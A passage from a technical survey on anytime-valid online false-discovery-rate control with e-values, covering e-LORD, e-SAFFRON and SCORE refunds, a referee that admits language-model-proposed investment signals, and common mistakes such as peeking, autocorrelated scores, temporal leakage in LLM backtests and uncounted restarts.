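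The related e-SAFFRON procedure uses none of its budget on a test whose e-value reaches a preset level, 10 by default, even if the analyst does not reject the null. In exchange, its starting budget is 10% smaller by default. This tradeoff helps when many nulls are false, because false nulls often produce large e-values, and those tests do not reduce the budget.

Zhang and colleagues simulated 500 normal observations in which nearby tests were correlated. The original SAFFRON, which uses p-values, had an FDR far above the 5% target. Both e-LORD and e-SAFFRON stayed below the target and had much more power than e-LOND, but part of this gain may come from the weights. With a constant share ω, e-LORD is the same as e-LOND with geometric weights, and the simulation's rule always kept the share between zero and 1%. An analyst who gave e-LOND similar weights would probably get much of the same gain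 without needing conditional validity.

On the taxi data, e-LORD made 47 discoveries, e-SAFFRON 46 and e-LOND 33. Between 6% and 9% of each method's discoveries fell outside the marked events. Xu and colleagues counted only 8 discoveries for e-LOND on the same data, so the two studies' counts are not comparable. On monthly prices of the Nasdaq stock index, e-LORD flagged a long stretch that included the dot-com bubble, while e-LOND flagged only an early change. This result is harder to interpret because e-LORD kept flagging months after the bubble had burst, and the e-values relied on an estimated correction to make them conditionally valid.

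A long stretch without discoveries can use up nearly the whole budget and make further discoveries almost impossible, a problem called alpha-death. To counter it, Zhang and colleagues offer a version that gives older discoveries less weight and controls an FDR discounted in the same way. Every test still draws on the same finite budget, so with the same shares this version's thresholds are never lower than those of e-LORD, and discounting alone does not restore power.

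### Refunds for strong evidence

An e-value of 500 has the same effect in e-LORD as one of 21 if the threshold is 20. *SCORE* (Kuang, Gang and Xia, 2026) returns some of the budget a test used when its e-value exceeds the threshold. The usual proof bounds the rejection indicator, which is 1 for a rejection and 0 otherwise, by the level times the e-value. When that product is above 1, the bound is larger than necessary, and SCORE returns the excess to the budget, up to the full amount the test used.

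An e-value only has to exceed its threshold by 1 to earn a full refund. Suppose the level is 0.05, so the threshold is 20. If the e-value is 20.5, its product with the level is 1.025. The refund is the excess over 1, which is 0.025, or half of the charge. If the e-value is 21 or more, the full charge is refunded. In the earlier example where the first e-value is 100, the version of e-LOND with refunds lowers the second threshold from 30 to 20. Like e-LORD, all SCORE procedures need conditional validity.

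A more aggressive version, SCORE+, takes the amount each past test counts against the false discovery limit and divides it by the current number of discoveries, so each new discovery reduces the amount for every earlier test. It also requires that, given the past, a larger e-value for a true null does not tend to go with fewer total discoveries. This holds if the e-values are independent and more evidence never makes later thresholds stricter. It could fail if later candidates tend to be wrong exactly when an earlier one is right, as with signals that bet on opposite movements of the same market.

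Kuang and colleagues ran 500 simulations of 1,000 hypotheses in each setting. The refunds gave moderate but consistent gains in power over e-LORD and e-SAFFRON, and SCORE+ had the most power. All methods kept the FDR below the target, whether the data were independent or each observation depended on the one before. Kuang and colleagues expect refunds to help most when strong and borderline signals are mixed, because refunds from the strong signals can then be used to test the others. Refunds add little if all the signals are strong, since there is little left to find, and they have no effect if no signal crosses its threshold, since nothing is refunded.

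They also applied the procedures to a screen of 417,026 interactions between chemicals and yeast strains, with a target FDR of 10%.

| Procedure | Original | With refunds | SCORE+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LORD type | 25,954 | 28,808 | 44,210 |
| SAFFRON type | 29,867 | 37,748 | 43,624 |

Refunds alone increased the number of discoveries by 11% for e-LORD and 26% for e-SAFFRON, and SCORE+ increased it by 70% and 46%. Nobody knows which interactions are real, so we cannot confirm from these counts that the FDR stayed below 10%. The figures for SCORE+ also depend on an assumption about dependence that is hard to check in a screen where many tests share a chemical or a strain.

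### Evidence that keeps growing after arrival

Testing a forecaster takes months, so a new entrant usually arrives while the platform is still collecting scores for earlier ones. Xu and Ramdas call this setting doubly sequential. The e-LOND proof uses only the number of discoveries when each decision is made, so tests may overlap and finish in any order. The analyst may end a test when its e-process crosses the current threshold, even though that threshold depends on the other tests. This requires each e-process to be valid in the shared information set, as in the monitored panel.

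The platform can keep each test open until it rejects the null. It can apply online e-BH to the current e-values every day and freeze each e-value on the day it rejects the corresponding null. Each true null then enters the bound on the FDP with its e-value at a single stopping time, the day of its rejection, so the SupFDR is at most α. The same argument works with equal weights, so for a fixed panel, an organiser who stops betting on each forecaster after rejecting that forecaster's null gets a stronger guarantee than the one Lin and colleagues state for e-BH, which holds at one stopping time.

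If each e-process is valid only in its own information set, the platform can apply online e-BH to adjusted peaks instead.

| What the analyst can assume about dependence | Can earlier non-rejections become rejections? | Do e-values keep updating after arrival? | Suitable procedure | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | e-LOND, improved by closure (short streams) or donation (long streams) | SupFDR |
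| Nothing | Yes | No | Online e-BH | SupFDR |
| E-processes valid in the shared information set | Yes | Yes, until rejection | Online e-BH with frozen rejections | SupFDR |
| E-processes valid only in their own information sets | Yes | Yes | Online e-BH with adjusted peaks | SupFDR |
| Each e-value valid given past decisions | No | No | e-LORD or e-SAFFRON, with refunds | SupFDR |
| The same, and larger e-values do not go with fewer discoveries | No | No | SCORE+ | FDR at any fixed number of tests |

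## Mistakes that void the guarantees

The guarantees for a stream of forecasters or signals hold only if every bet was fair under the null when the analyst placed it. An analyst can break this condition without noticing, for instance by dropping a question after it resolves. Qu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Propose, Don't Judge*, studied a system exposed to most such mistakes. Language models propose investment signals, and a statistical procedure that the models cannot change, which the paper calls the referee, decides which signals to admit to a portfolio.

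### A referee for investment signals

An investment signal ranks stocks by a characteristic such as their recent returns. Its daily score is the rank correlation between the previous day's ranking and the day's returns, a number between −1 and 1. A good signal's daily score averages only 0.02 or 0.03, with a standard deviation of about 0.12, so it takes years to tell skill from luck. The real data cover the CSI 500, an index of 500 Chinese stocks, from January 2015 to August 2026.

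The null for each signal is that its expected score, given everything known the day before, is never above zero. This is the strong null with the score in place of the score difference. From the day after submission, the referee multiplies the signal's capital by 1 + λ_t × score. It computes λ_t from the signal's earlier scores and limits it so that the capital can't fall by more than 80% in a single day.

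The referee admits signals using online e-BH at the 5% level. It reserves 2,000 slots with equal weights, and every submission takes one permanently. A signal admitted alone must have a capital of at least 2,000/0.05 = 40,000, while two signals admitted together must have at least 20,000 each. The referee freezes a signal's capital on the day it admits the signal.

Qu and colleagues compared this referee with three flawed ones. The peeking referee runs a t-test every day from day 60 and admits a signal at the first p-value of 0.05 or less. Another lowers the required capital as a signal ages, and the last admits every signal after 126 trading days. The signals came from a language model or a simple script that cycled through signal types.

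| Referee | Simulation, script: false admissions per submission | Real data, script: false admissions per run | Real data, language model: false admissions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 0.00 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Peeking | 0.31 | 86.2 | 37.4 |
| Falling threshold | 0.27 | 105.2 | 43.5 |
| No test | 0.84 | 196.0 | 78.0 |

On the real data, an admitted signal counts as a false admission if it averaged less than 0.015 after submission, roughly what it needs to cover trading costs. The guarantee covers only signals with no edge, so the 11.7 false admissions, none of which had a negative average, do not contradict it. The average also includes the days on which the referee based its decision, which favours a referee that admits late. If we count only the days after admission, the valid referee made 17.6 false admissions with the script, and the others made 91 to 196.

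A careful fixed-sample procedure did much better than the flawed referees. It tested each signal once, after 500 trading days, and applied Benjamini–Hochberg. With four types of signal, it made 16.4 false admissions, close to the valid referee's 11.7. With nine types, many of which had small positive edges, it made 41.4, compared with the valid referee's 9.8.

The valid referee's main drawback is delay. It took about 500 trading days to admit a good signal, and the resulting portfolio had a lower risk-adjusted return than one that admitted every signal.

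### Scores that depend on the day before

Qu and colleagues also simulated ten years of scores for worthless signals, with a long-run average score of exactly zero. Using the threshold for a single test at a nominal 5%, a referee betting on the raw scores admitted 2.1% of these signals when successive scores were uncorrelated, 6.0% when their autocorrelation was 0.2, and 15.4% when it was 0.4.

Suppose a worthless signal scores 0.12 one day, which is an ordinary fluctuation. If its scores have an autocorrelation of 0.2, its expected score the next day is 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.024, as high as a good signal's average. A bet on the next day is then favourable, so the capital is not a supermartingale. Positive autocorrelation also makes lucky runs last longer. Compared with independent scores, the variance of a long sum is 1.5 times as large at an autocorrelation of 0.2 and 2.3 times as large at 0.4.

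For these signals, the expected score given the day before is sometimes positive, so the null that the referee tests is false. An investor cares about a different null, that the long-run average is at most zero, and it is true for these signals. The excess admissions come from treating a rejection of the first null as a rejection of the second.

Dependence does not void the guarantees if it leaves the expected score unchanged, as was true of the earlier bets on score differences. For example, *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2026) requires only that the mean given the past be constant, so calm and turbulent periods may alternate.

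To repair the test, the referee bets on

score on day t − ρ̂_t × score on day t − 1,

where ρ̂_t is an estimate of the autocorrelation from earlier days. Both ρ̂_t and the previous score are settled before the bet. If the estimate is right and each score depends only on the one before it, a worthless signal's adjusted score has an expected value of zero given the past. The expected factor is then 1, and the capital is a supermartingale again. With this adjustment, the referee admitted 2.0% of worthless signals at an autocorrelation of 0.2 and 2.4% at 0.4.

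The theorem covers only the null about adjusted scores. The evidence that the repair controls false admissions for the long-run average comes from the simulation, which used one simple pattern of dependence. The repair also detects good signals more slowly. At an autocorrelation of 0.4, the median time to admit a signal with an average score of 0.03 rose from 227 to 384 days.

An analyst can check for this problem by measuring the correlation between each score and the previous one, then running the test on scores simulated with the same correlation but no skill. Comparisons of two forecasters need no correction for this if the null hypothesis is about the expected score difference given the past, as the strong and weak nulls are.

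### Data the proposer has already seen

Someone who tries many signals on old data and submits the best has selected it partly for its luck. Over 500 days, the average score of a worthless signal has a standard error of 0.12/√500, or about 0.005. The best of 200 independent worthless signals therefore averages about 0.015. A constant bet of 0.8 on those 500 days would turn 1 unit into about 36, enough to reject at the 5% level. On new days the signal's expected score is zero, so the bet is fair. A typical symptom is capital that grows steadily on the old data and stalls on the first new day.

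The referee avoids this by scoring only the days after submission, but its guarantee also requires that the proposer have no information about those days. A language model run on historical data from 2018 may have been trained on text about 2019. Qu and colleagues therefore do not apply the guarantee to the language models' results on historical data.

Tests of language models on past questions have the same weakness. A common check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) applied a similar comparison to five leading models, using only ForecastBench questions that resolved after the cutoff. None of the models could have memorised an outcome, yet four did significantly better on the older questions, by up to 0.061 Brier points. Models know more about the period near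 their cutoff, and this produces the same gap in scores as leakage.

Even partial leakage matters. Suppose that, without leakage, a model would give a 60% probability to an event that happened, for a squared error of 0.16. If partial leakage raises the forecast to 80%, the error falls to 0.04. That drop is three-quarters of the gain from complete memorisation.

Search tools can also leak. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) notes that later material gets past date filters because the dates on web pages are unreliable. The safest remedy is to test on questions that are still open. For past questions, Zhang and Stadie estimate the leakage by comparing the model with a similar one whose training ended earlier, or by looking for a jump in scores at the cutoff.

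### Bets and scoring rules chosen too late

In the earlier example with forecasts of 70% and 50%, the bet multiplies the capital by 1.3 if the event happens and by 0.55 if it doesn't, which is fair when the event has probability 0.6. Suppose the analyst cancels the bet whenever the event doesn't happen, perhaps calling those days unrepresentative. The expected factor is then 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.18. The capital never falls and is certain to reach 20, taking 20 days on average.

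Software can let future outcomes influence earlier bets. This happens when an analyst computes the bet size, the variance or the autocorrelation from the whole record and then replays the bets from the first day. Deleting the last month of data and recomputing can reveal the error: if any earlier bet changes, it depended on later data. The analyst can avoid this by computing each bet from earlier data only and recording it before the outcome arrives. If several forecasters' results arrive at different times, the bet must also be fair given the shared information set.

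Lowering the threshold later is just as harmful. The referee with the falling threshold divides the required capital by e^(age/τ), where τ sets how fast the threshold falls. A signal that nobody had ever bet on would keep a capital of 1 and still gain admission at an age of about 3τ.

The choice of scoring rule can decide which forecaster comes out ahead. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three AI weather models with a leading physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model tended to do best when they scored only the cases in which a record occurred. The AI models generally did better under scores that emphasise extremes but also count false alarms. An analyst who chose the score after seeing these results could have favoured either type of model.

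An analyst can use two scoring rules by naming both in advance and running each test at half the error level. But choosing a score in advance does not make it useful. The referee's daily score favoured short-term reversal signals, whose profits barely covered their trading costs, and it admitted almost no momentum signals, which are profitable only when held for a month or more. Qu and colleagues suggest scoring signals over the period investors will hold them, but a fair test of that change needs new data.

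### Bounds that are too small

If a score difference can be more negative than the analyst assumed, a single outcome can push the capital below zero, and Ville's inequality no longer applies. Suppose forecaster p gives each of a series of independent events a 99.95% probability, forecaster q gives each 95%, and an analyst assumes that the logarithmic score differences stay between −1 and 1. The score of p minus the score of q is +0.05 if the event happens and −4.6 if it does not. The forecasters have equal expected scores when the event's probability is about 98.9%.

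With λ = 0.5, the factor is 1.025 when the event happens and 1 − 2.3 = −1.3 when it does not. The capital reaches 20 after 120 events in a row, which has a probability of about 27%. The false alarm rate is therefore at least 27% instead of 5%, even if the analyst resets negative capital to zero. The record looks excellent until the first time the event does not happen. A negative factor is the clearest sign of this mistake, but any bound taken from the largest difference observed so far is also suspect.

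A smaller mistake, caused by notation, is to set c = 1 for Brier differences, which lie between −1 and 1. Choe and Ramdas require score differences of at most c/2 in size, so c must be 2. They also prove that the bound can change from round to round, as long as the analyst knows it before the outcome. The referee uses such a bound because subtracting part of the previous score widens the possible range. At an estimated autocorrelation of 0.4, the adjusted score can reach 1.4 in size, so the largest permitted bet falls from 0.8 to 0.57. Using the widest conceivable range every day would also be valid, but in the simulation at that autocorrelation it raised the median wait from 384 to 462 days.

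### Questions dropped after they resolve

Scoring forecasters only on disasters that happened rewards those who always predict disaster. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated a forecaster who made the best possible predictions and an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each of them. Over all outcomes, the best forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. Over the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 compared with 2.12.

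The same effect helps explain the conflicting weather results. Biegert and colleagues found that the AI models predicted too few extremes and lost points mostly through misses, while the physics-based model lost more through false alarms. Scoring only the records that occurred ignores false alarms. But one of the alternative scores penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size, so it can favour cautious forecasts.

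Sorting results by outcome can mislead. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that even a calibrated forecaster appears to underpredict when an analyst looks only at extreme events.

Skipping questions is harmless if the decision uses only what is known before the outcome, as in the earlier test of Sundays alone. Choe and Ramdas show that their e-process and confidence sequence then remain valid for the average over the questions kept. For example, an analyst could restrict the comparison to days after a market crash, but could not then keep only the days when the market recovered. The referee applies this principle to stocks by excluding those that hit their daily price limit the day before. It also takes index membership from the most recent earlier list, so companies that later failed stay in the data.

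If a forecaster declines a question before the deadline, the analyst can skip it, but the result then covers only the questions that both forecasters answered. A forecast withdrawn after the outcome must still count. If the outcome is missing, perhaps because a storm destroyed the rain gauge, the analyst can multiply the capital by the smaller of the two possible factors. The recorded capital is then never higher than it would have been with the true outcome.

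Selection can also happen when someone writes the questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that has shut down. Later news seldom mentions it, so a program that generates questions from that news will rarely produce any about the company's results, although people at the time would have asked about them. A question about a company's results therefore hints that the company survived. Counting the questions announced, scored and dropped, split by outcome, reveals many of these problems.

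### Restarts that nobody counts

Stopping a test early is safe, but restarting it with fresh capital after a loss gives the analyst another chance of a false alarm. Ten such attempts on independent data can raise the chance of at least one false alarm from 5% to 40%. Similarly, *FissionGuard* (2026), a study of watermark detection in text, limits the chance of any false report to at most 10% within one continuous unwatermarked text, but each new text adds another chance of a false report.

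Qu and colleagues simulated a proposer that resubmitted rejected signals under new names. The resubmissions added 0.027 false admissions per submission with the peeking referee and 0.009 with the falling threshold. They added none with the valid referee, because every copy uses another of the 2,000 slots and still needs the full capital. In other settings, a restart often shows up as a record that begins just after a losing streak.

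The simplest remedy is to carry the old capital into the new test. *E-Statistics, Group Invariance and Anytime Valid Testing* (2022) confirms that this preserves the error guarantee. If the first test ended with capital of 0.2, the second must reach 100 for the product to reach 20. Koning and van Meer prove a similar rule for tests with a planned end. If the chance of an eventual rejection under the null has fallen to 1%, the analyst may abandon the test and start any new one at the 1% level.

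Some procedures restart on purpose and offer a different guarantee. To decide when an admitted signal has stopped working, the referee starts a new bet against it every day and removes the signal when the bets' total capital reaches 1,260. A signal that still works lasts at least 1,260 trading days on average before the referee removes it by mistake. The chance of a false removal within t days is at most t/1,260, but over ten years (about 2,520 trading days) this bound exceeds 1 and is therefore uninformative.

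### Outcomes that change later

Agencies revise economic figures, and weather services correct faulty readings. If an analyst settles a bet as "no rain" and the station later reports rain, the factor in the running example changes from 0.55 to 1.3, which raises the capital from 8.5 to 20.1. An analyst who investigates only the outcomes that hurt the favoured forecaster will mostly find corrections that help that forecaster.

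The analyst should decide in advance which release of the data settles each bet. Using the first release allows quick settlement, and later revisions do not affect a conclusion about first releases. If the final figure matters more, the bet stays open until a fixed later date, and the methods for lagged outcomes apply.

Revisions can also favour one forecaster. Biegert and colleagues warn that reanalyses, which reconstruct past weather after the fact, may contain information that was unavailable at forecast time. AI models also train on reanalyses, so scoring forecasts against them gives those models an advantage. Their comparison used the weather estimates from which the forecasts started. Qu and colleagues hid company accounts from the system until their announcement date and stored a digital fingerprint of each data file to reveal any later change.

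### What to record before the first forecast

Qu and colleagues fixed the error level, the limit on bets and the list of possible signals in advance, and they published 12 dated amendments to their plan. The amendments show, for example, that they designed the final portfolio rules after seeing earlier results. A similar record for a forecast comparison would include:

- **Hypothesis:** the exact null, and the information on which expected scores depend.
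- **Score:** the scoring rule, its bounds and any truncation of extreme forecasts.
- **Bet:** the formula, all its settings and the data it may use.
- **Error control:** the level, the threshold, the weight of each hypothesis and the treatment of restarts and resubmissions.
- **Questions:** the rule for including them, the forecast deadline and the treatment of missing forecasts and cancelled questions.
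- **Outcomes:** the source, the release that counts and the settlement date.
- **Forecasters:** the model version, training cutoff and search tools, or the equivalent for people.
- **Log:** a timestamped public copy of the plan, a fingerprint of the code and data, and a place to add forecasts, bets and amendments without deleting earlier entries.
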